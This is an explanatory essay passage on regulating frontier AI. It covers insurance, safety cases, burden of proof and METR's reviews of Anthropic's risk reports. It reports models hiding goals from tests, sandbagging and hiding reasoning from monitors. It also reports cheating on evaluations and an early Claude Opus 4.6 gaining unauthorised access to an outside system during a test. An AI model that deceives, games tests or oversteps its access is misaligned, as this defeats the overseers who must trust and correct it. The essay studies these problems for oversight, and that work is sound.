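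Even below the policy limit, rare events give an insurer little feedback. If a large cyberattack has a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance of going ten years without one. An insurer that puts the probability at 0.2% can charge a fifth of the price, win most of the clients and look well run for a decade. A solvency regulator can stop this by checking whether the assumed probability is reasonable, but then it still has to judge evaluations. The same problem arises in setting the minimum cover if more dangerous models need more of it, because someone has to decide which models are more dangerous.

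The regulator could avoid estimating the probability by making insurers hold the full amount of each policy in safe assets. Catastrophe bonds work this way. Investors put up the money in advance, a separate legal entity holds it as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a regular fee. If a catastrophe meets the agreed definition, the money pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a license. The investors would then have to judge the evaluations, and they would lose their own money if they judged badly. But the available capital limits how much cover they can provide, and it could not reach $16 trillion.

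For now, insurers seem more inclined to avoid AI than to supervise it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients use, or whether and how clients control them. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any record of losses, and that developers rarely buy cover for the largest harms because they could never pay those damages. A legal requirement to buy insurance would create demand, but it wouldn't give insurers the expertise to interpret evaluations, so they would probably need the same independent verifiers as the FRONTIER Act.

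Insurance could still improve on the bill by having insurers hire the verifiers, because an insurer loses money if an assessment is too optimistic. A company that insures many developers also has more reason to pay for better tests than any one of them. A blog post by the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire safety, where a company that insures a whole neighbourhood gains more than a single homeowner does. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the developers own such an insurer together, so that each would pay for the others' accidents. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and share the cost of safety research. Dattani works at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

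Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay premiums based on the risk they create. The government could then reward safer developers directly, but the officials who set the premiums would have to compare how dangerous different companies' models are and defend that comparison to the companies that paid more.

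## How does a safety case put the burden of proof on the developer?

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its model is safe enough for a stated use and support each step with evidence. Licensed verifiers and insurers, by contrast, have to find out for themselves how dangerous a developer's models are. The regulator doesn't need to write any tests for a safety case, but somebody has to decide whether the developer's tests support its conclusion.

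The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the regulator sets the goal and the operator works out how to meet it, because fixed standards can lag behind a fast-changing industry. The same reasoning appeals to people who worry about outdated AI tests.

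### What the developer has to write

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The top claim states what "safe enough" means. In their sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
- The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that, if they are all true, make the top claim true.
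- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It can include evaluation results, expert opinions and records of how staff trained the model.
- The context sets the limits within which the case holds, such as the version of the model, who can use it, with what safeguards and for how long.

Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the context in the sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools. Once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. A careful developer also lists the "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it looks good.

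A safety case covers one model in one setting, unlike a safety framework, which applies to all of a company's models. A developer can comply with California's law by following a weak framework. In a safety case, the developer would also have to show that following the framework makes the model safe enough, for example by justifying where it set its capability thresholds.

### Two burdens of proof

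The phrase "burden of proof" covers two separate rules, one for who must produce the evidence and one for who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that, after all the testing, a well-informed expert puts the chance that a model would give attackers serious help at 30%. On the same evidence, the developer can probably release the model if the government has to prove danger, but probably can't if the developer has to prove safety.

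The blog post *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that both burdens should move to developers. It criticizes treating a model as safe whenever evaluators fail to find a danger, because evaluators may be unable to detect some dangers and usually have less money, expertise and access than the developer. Its template is drug approval, in which a company must do the research and wait for the government's decision before selling the drug.

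Most current laws and proposals go only part of the way:

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer reports the assessments it chose to do | Developer can release the model |
| EU, duties for models with systemic risk | Provider evaluates the model and reports | Provider can sell the model unless the Commission intervenes |
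| EU, rebuttal of the compute presumption | Provider | Provider keeps the extra duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer gives access, and a licensed verifier assesses | Developer can normally keep selling; an emergency order needs evidence |
| Safety case as a duty to inform | Developer | Developer can release the model |
| Safety case as a condition of a license | Developer | Developer can't release the model |

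Buhl and colleagues discuss both options in the last two rows. A government could require developers to submit safety cases without having any power to reject them, and officials would at least learn how the best developers reason about safety. Or it could require approval first, as British regulators do for nuclear plants. Of the two, only the second shifts both burdens. The EU's rebuttal rule also puts both on the provider, but a provider that loses is only denied an exemption and can still sell its model.

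The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the second burden matters. Under California's law, critics and the Attorney General had to show that OpenAI was wrong to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the law had required a safety case before release, OpenAI would have had to support that assumption or show that its safeguards were good enough without it.

### An inability argument about cyberattacks

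The simplest argument for safety is that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop this argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

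To show that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the developer first divides attacks into familiar and entirely new kinds. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for the new kinds the developer relies on monitoring after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and being able to take the model offline quickly.

For familiar kinds of risk, the developer lists threats, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to a cybersecurity apprentice's level. The developer tests the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

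The developer can't let people attack a real power grid, so it uses substitute tasks. The template suggests hacking contests in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of tasks tests the ability to find vulnerabilities, and another tests the ability to exploit them.

In an invented example, non-experts using only internet search solve 10% of the tasks on finding vulnerabilities, and apprentices solve 30%. With the model's help, the non-experts solve 18%, which is still well below the apprentices' score. The developer's staff then build an automated agent from the model and give it better tools, and the agent solves 34% on its own. The inability claim fails, because an attacker could build a similar agent. Under the template, developers should consider both kinds of test and set the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for methods that the evaluators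 haven't tried.

In words, the claims are these:

| Claim | Evidence the developer might give | Does it rest on a capability evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan to revise the case, a plan to withdraw the model | No |
| The listed threats include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Threat research, checks by outside experts | No |
| The tasks represent the threat | Expert opinion, experiments with people | Yes |
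| The pass mark separates a non-expert from an apprentice | Scores of people at each level | Yes |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Results, independent review | Yes |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Records of the attempts, transcripts, further training | Yes |
| The model did not hold back | Further training, trends across earlier models | Yes |

Five of the seven claims depend on a capability evaluation. The developer has taken over designing and running the tests, but the case is still only as good as those tests.

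**Do the tasks represent the threat?** Experts can compare the skills needed for a contest with those needed for a real attack, and experiments can show how people at different skill levels perform. But volunteers in a study don't have the motives or practical problems of real attackers. The developer also benefits from choosing tasks on which its model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice. They also admit that the template measures whether a model makes attackers more skilled and doesn't properly cover larger or more frequent attacks. A model that lets one competent hacker attack a thousand companies at once could do great damage even if it made no attacker more skilled.

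**Was elicitation strong enough?** For the more sophisticated threats, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until more effort brings little improvement. They should then give an independent reviewer a report and the transcripts of individual runs. A foreign intelligence service could still get more out of the model than the evaluators did if it has a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on.

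To check whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test, evaluators can train it further on worked solutions. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model could resist such training only after a sudden jump in ability, which the developer can look for in the trend across earlier models. But further training can also miss a hidden ability if the worked solutions are poor. In 2024 they considered deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of the time, though by the summer of 2025 METR thought it worth checking for in GPT-5.

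Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims without giving evidence. One is that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways for an evaluation to miss an ability. A reviewer has to notice such assumptions and decide whether to accept them.

### Judging tests that nobody has seen before

This argument doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. If models start to solve all the hacking contests, the developer can switch to simulated networks, measure how people do on them, and use the new results to support the same claim, without waiting for an agency to approve a new test. This is the main way safety cases address the problem of outdated tests, and it's a good one, since the developer often knows before anyone else that a test has stopped working.

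But safety cases make the reviewer's work harder. An agency that uses its own test on every model gradually learns where its results are misleading. A reviewer of safety cases may get different tests from each developer, and different ones again six months later. Each time, the reviewer has to work out whether the tasks represent the threat and whether the pass mark is right. Scores from different companies may not be comparable.

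Reviewing a safety case can take months of work. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time.

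The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model was not highly skilled at acting covertly on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that this would also hold in actual use, which is what matters for safety. A reviewer who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference. Three months is also a long time compared with how long a test stays useful. A full-time team could work faster, but the developer might then reply with new evidence that the reviewers would have to assess.

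### When the model is capable enough to do harm

An inability argument fails once the model has the dangerous ability. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. A developer of a leading model could therefore hardly claim today that the model can't help a non-expert reach apprentice level.

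The developer then has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, which takes different evidence. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It uses this estimate in a numerical model of how much the AI assistant would help people do harm. Such a model would use figures like the ten hours AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex.

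Capability evaluations remain part of the argument. AISI says a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must still show that the model can't cause harm on purpose. Otherwise the model itself might get around the safeguards.

For a model that could do so, the developer would have to show that it can contain the model or that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect such cases to rely more on how developers trained the model and on what happens inside it, but they say no well-established methods exist yet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one possible case, based on a training method in which AI models argue against each other in front of a judge. Reviewers of such a case would need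 to understand training methods as well as evaluations.

### Who would review the cases?

Buhl and colleagues think a capable reviewer would be one of the most important conditions for using safety cases well. The review body would need people who understand frontier AI and risk assessment, time to examine each case in depth, the power to demand information, and access to the model. Like Ball, they expect governments to have trouble attracting such people, but they suggest paying them more. Without a good reviewer, errors and wishful thinking in a safety case may go unnoticed.

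The proposed solution is to start with a provisional body that only gives advice, and let it make decisions once it has reviewed enough cases to judge them well. Outside organisations could repeat some of the evaluations, or write an opposing case that argues the model is dangerous. This seems sensible, but it means developers would produce safety cases for some time before anyone could reject a bad one.

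AISI looked like a natural place to build this skill. In August 2024, it announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it wanted to become a hub for research on safety cases. Its staff would write outlines of safety cases for more advanced models, help others write them, and look for weaknesses. It had already begun working on such outlines with two frontier developers.

AISI's blog has three posts in the category "Safety Cases", the last from February 2025. AISI published outlines about safeguards and alignment in May 2025, but much of its later work has been on the evidence a safety case would need. In July 2025 it published a procedure for elicitation experiments, and in December it tested ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose. In 2026 it found that giving an AI agent more computing power changes the agent's measured ability, and that models had cheated in all of AISI's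 cyber capability evaluations.

This work deals with the claims on which an inability argument is most likely to fail, so it probably prepares a reviewer better than writing more outlines would. But AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as voluntary, which is very different from deciding whether a company may release a model.

A detailed and consistent safety case used to give reviewers good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. In another paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true when staff work under time pressure and use AI to produce the text. They propose requiring whoever approves a model to show that they can explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and challenge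 weak points. They devised tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

### Are these really safety cases?

Engineers experienced with safety cases have doubts about the AI version. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the name and rely on the reputation of safety cases but leave out much of the method. If they are right, the use of safety cases in other industries is not a reason to trust the ones written for AI.

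Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, with test flights as one part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it's safe to release because testers found nothing wrong.

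They also found that the cyber template lists evidence under the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but gives no argument connecting the two. The missing step is weak, because the evidence consists of monitoring and response plans, which could at most show that the developer would limit the damage from a new attack. To conclude that there is "no unacceptable risk", the developer would have to argue that it could always respond before the damage became serious. Goemans and colleagues themselves list the possibility that harm comes too fast as a defeater, and don't resolve it.

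Defenders of AI safety cases have several replies. Goemans and colleagues wrote that older methods may not transfer well to frontier AI, and they presented their template as one part of a future safety case. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. An engineer can calculate how a turbine blade will behave before anyone makes it, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Buhl and colleagues had already written in 2024 that developers should start a safety case during development and keep updating it after release.

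The York group knows about that passage and fairly calls it brief. Developers can do more about safety during training than the published cases suggest. In October 2026, for example, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available biological models was an effective safeguard, although later training might undo it. A safety case that starts with the finished model gives a developer little reason to consider such a step while it's still easy to take.

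Another criticism, from Habli and colleagues, is that safety cases for frontier AI usually look at the model apart from any particular use, although harm also depends on the product, people and organisation around it. They would combine the argument about the model with arguments about the whole system and its ethical effects. This would work well for a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis, but it's harder for a developer that offers a chatbot to everyone, because the context then includes almost anything a person might do with it.

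Neither supporters nor critics can point to much proof that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they make systems safer.

### Would the burden amount to a ban?

A rule that requires developers to prove their models are safe bans frontier AI if nobody knows how to prove it. People who favour safety cases have given support to the premise that nobody does. In February 2025, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, said that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI were not yet possible. *Shifting the burden of proof* also gave no concrete answer to what evidence would be enough.

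A government that didn't want a ban might be tempted to pretend that developers had proved their systems safe. It could accept thousands of pages that only a company with a large compliance department can produce, or let developers prove something narrow and easy that has little to do with the danger. Either would leave the public with the drawbacks of a strict rule and little of the protection.

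The usual answer is that the government can choose how much evidence is enough. In court, the side with the burden of proof must sometimes prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and sometimes only show that its account is more likely than not. A regulator could likewise place the burden on developers and still accept some risk. It would have to accept some, because operating experience could not come close to proving that a system meets even the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Showing with 95% confidence, from a clean record alone, that an event has a yearly chance below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of operation without that event.

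British safety law's standard for this is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. It would prevent $200 million of expected damage a year, so a developer would have to adopt it if it cost $100 million but could probably leave it out if it cost $10 billion. Buhl and colleagues describe how many industries apply this standard only to a middle range of risks and treat an activity with risks above that range as unacceptable, whatever the safeguards cost.

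The standard works less well for the most extreme risks. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, no safeguard is too expensive and the developer can never stop adding them. Even for lesser catastrophes, nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points. Goemans and colleagues chose a standard in words because they thought evaluators couldn't reliably check a numerical one, and they left open how much risk is acceptable. A lower standard therefore avoids the ban but leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

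A developer that can't make a convincing case for releasing a model to everyone may still be able to justify a more limited release. For example, it could offer the model only to vetted security companies or leave out the tools that make it dangerous. The burden of proof would then limit how people use the model without keeping it off the market.

Some models could not be released under any standard that a government could defend. Buhl and colleagues accept this, and think developers shouldn't deploy a sufficiently dangerous system until they can be reasonably confident that its risk is acceptable. As its supporters intend, this rule would effectively ban such systems until researchers find a way to show that they are safe enough.

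## What happened when outsiders checked a developer's safety argument?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has argued in published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although no law requires it to get that argument approved. It has let METR examine parts of the reports along with unpublished evidence. METR's reviews are the fullest public record of an outsider judging such an argument. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but by May 2026 it was relying on evidence that Anthropic's report didn't contain.

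### The pilot report of 2025

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was written as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety framework. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

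Anthropic examined nine such routes to catastrophe. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during those tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read a critical review by an internal Anthropic team and the full text of the argument, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that their verdict would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies, to guard against false answers.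 It managed to interview one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led to the most important correction. Claude reasons in writing before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading that reasoning. If training penalises a model for incriminating thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked its own records, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this mistake by testing the model or by looking for gaps in the argument.

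METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model could learn to conceal bad goals, or to recognise a test, without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reasoning that showed no sign of either was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR still accepted the conclusion because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given little cause for concern. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

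### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. This time METR had three weeks and access to the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests relied heavily on invented scenarios, including traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and METR expected the model to recognise many of them as artificial.

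METR also had evidence that the tests missed some bad behaviour. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different software and methods of detecting cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR inferred that Anthropic might have missed other misbehaviour, though cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe.

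Some of what Anthropic told METR in private reassured METR, and some made it trust the report less. An automatic scan for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments, but Anthropic's staff had looked over those and found nothing worse than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which was reassuring, but METR now thought it slightly more likely that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

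METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence looked weaker after August, when Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January, before METR's review began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed this one, then found the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

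The January break-in happened during a test in which the model was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it in March, so "no major incidents" partly meant that nobody had searched well enough. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

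### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review dealt with a different danger, that a model could automate research and development. Such a model might speed up work on weapons, or on still more powerful AI, faster than anyone could control. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model by this route at very low. Its argument had four steps:

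1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to its tools.
2. It therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early warning for other fields.
4. The risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

Models had reached the top score on most of Anthropic's tests for this kind of ability, so the company supported the first step mainly with a survey of 16 employees' opinions.

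The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people chose the most reassuring answer, that this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

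One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The survey's answer options weakened the argument more than the miscounted answer did. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced a unanimous "unlikely", even though 40% is far from very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

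The sample was also small, at 16 employees. Five of them gave a worrying answer at first. Even if none had, and Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, up to 17% of all staff might have given one, at 95% confidence.

METR thought the survey's wording might have pushed people towards reassuring answers. The title named the danger level at stake, and Anthropic told employees in the opening line that it would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The heading over the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested a higher risk, and nobody asked the other 11 whether they had underestimated the model. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

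METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well, however neutral the wording. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with the best possible tools from people who hadn't used the model much.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic did not explicitly argue for the third step, that the danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in biology or hacking. The second step ruled out only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

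METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because it had other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared other material, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still needed the outside evidence to agree with the conclusion.

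METR's objections took very different kinds of access and skill to find:

| Problem | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|
| The survey had only 16 participants | Anthropic's public documents |
| Five of the 16 first gave a worrying answer | Anthropic's public report on the model |
| Research could speed up dangerously without full automation | Careful reading |
| No argument that AI research would give early warning for other fields | Careful reading |
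| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | The survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately |
| The wording favoured reassuring answers | The survey questions |
| One missing answer counted as a "no" | Private correspondence |
| Nobody had shown what the model could actually do | Separate evaluations, or experience from public use |

An expert in surveys with no knowledge of AI could have found most of the problems in the table, given the private documents. All but the last are flaws in the argument. They show that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4.6 was safe, but determining whether it was safe required measuring the model.

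If the developer has the burden of proof, a regulator that can read safety arguments but can't test models can reject a bad argument and wait for a better one. In this case, it would have held back a model that METR considered safe in this respect. If the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, finding seven flaws in the developer's argument doesn't give it grounds to hold the model back.

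METR's outside evidence also had weaknesses. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was very imprecise. Even the upper end, 66 hours, is much shorter than most research projects, so the estimate supports METR's conclusion, but the margin won't last many more generations of models. Part of METR's evidence was the model's record in public use, which can't exist before release. A regulator deciding whether to let Opus 4.6 onto the market would have needed better measurements to make up for that missing record.

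Those measurements take time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it for ten business days on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called this a preliminary evaluation of the model's effect on AI research and said it was not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

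### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The argument had also become more elaborate. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. Anthropic listed reasons why it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed, and had Claude review the assessment.

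Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked one section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR and published their verdict in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

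METR had also relied on limited capabilities in 2025, when Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. The models of July 2026 were far more capable, and according to METR, Anthropic had not yet built an argument based on alignment or safeguards that was strong enough to replace the one based on limited capabilities.

METR was also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a verdict of "low" much weaker evidence. As an invented example, suppose that before the review there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a review of a low-risk model correctly returns "low" 95% of the time. If the review would wrongly return "low" for only 10% of high-risk models, a "low" verdict cuts the chance of high risk to under 3%. If it would wrongly return "low" for 60% of them, the chance falls only to about 14%.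 A regulator should therefore ask how often a method would miss a dangerous model before relying on a good result.

### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

In the May review, METR objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. From August to October 2026, it examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and internal performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

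Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main calculation. METR took a score that combines results from many benchmarks and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

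METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which the employees who voted said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust any safety argument that depends on asking staff how useful a model is.

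METR also used this access to review Anthropic's public August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

The disagreement was over how to describe an estimated speedup close to a factor of two. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would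 have been more informative than "less than two".

A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know about a threshold that Anthropic might already have crossed. Anyone with a copy of the private report could spot the omission without evaluation skills.

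On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Checks that use only public documents

Most developers have never given an outsider this much access, so most outside checks start from what a company publishes, such as its system cards. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 to make these checks more systematic, lists what a developer should disclose about its evaluations of chemical and biological risks. This includes how each test relates to a real threat, how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's ability, and how well people do on the same tasks. A reviewer can then mark which items a system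 card is missing.

This takes much less work than what METR did. The reviewer doesn't need the company's permission, can apply the same list to every developer, and uses no confidential material that the company would have to redact. Other people can also check the results easily. If Anthropic had been required to report this way, it would have had to publish the survey's possible answers, which would probably have exposed the survey's weakest feature.

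A reporting standard can only reveal missing information, so a complete report of a badly run evaluation will score better than an incomplete report of a good one. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure in 2025 was clear, and a reviewer with a checklist would have had no reason to mark it down, even though it was probably wrong.

A skilled reader without a checklist can go further, as long as the company is candid. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August report, devoted separate sections to several of Anthropic's admissions. One was that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, the same kind of problem that METR's question had revealed the year before. Another was that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Mowshowitz could criticise these lapses because Anthropic had described them. The public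 version left out the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, so public readers could not consider them.

Public checks would suit a regulator that wants to compare all developers and decide which to examine more closely. The closer examination would require private documents and, as the May review showed, the regulator's own measurements.

### One reviewer and a willing developer

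Nearly all of this evidence comes from one reviewer, METR, working with one company. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR wrote that assessment itself, so we learn less from it about how well an outsider can judge an argument the developer wrote.

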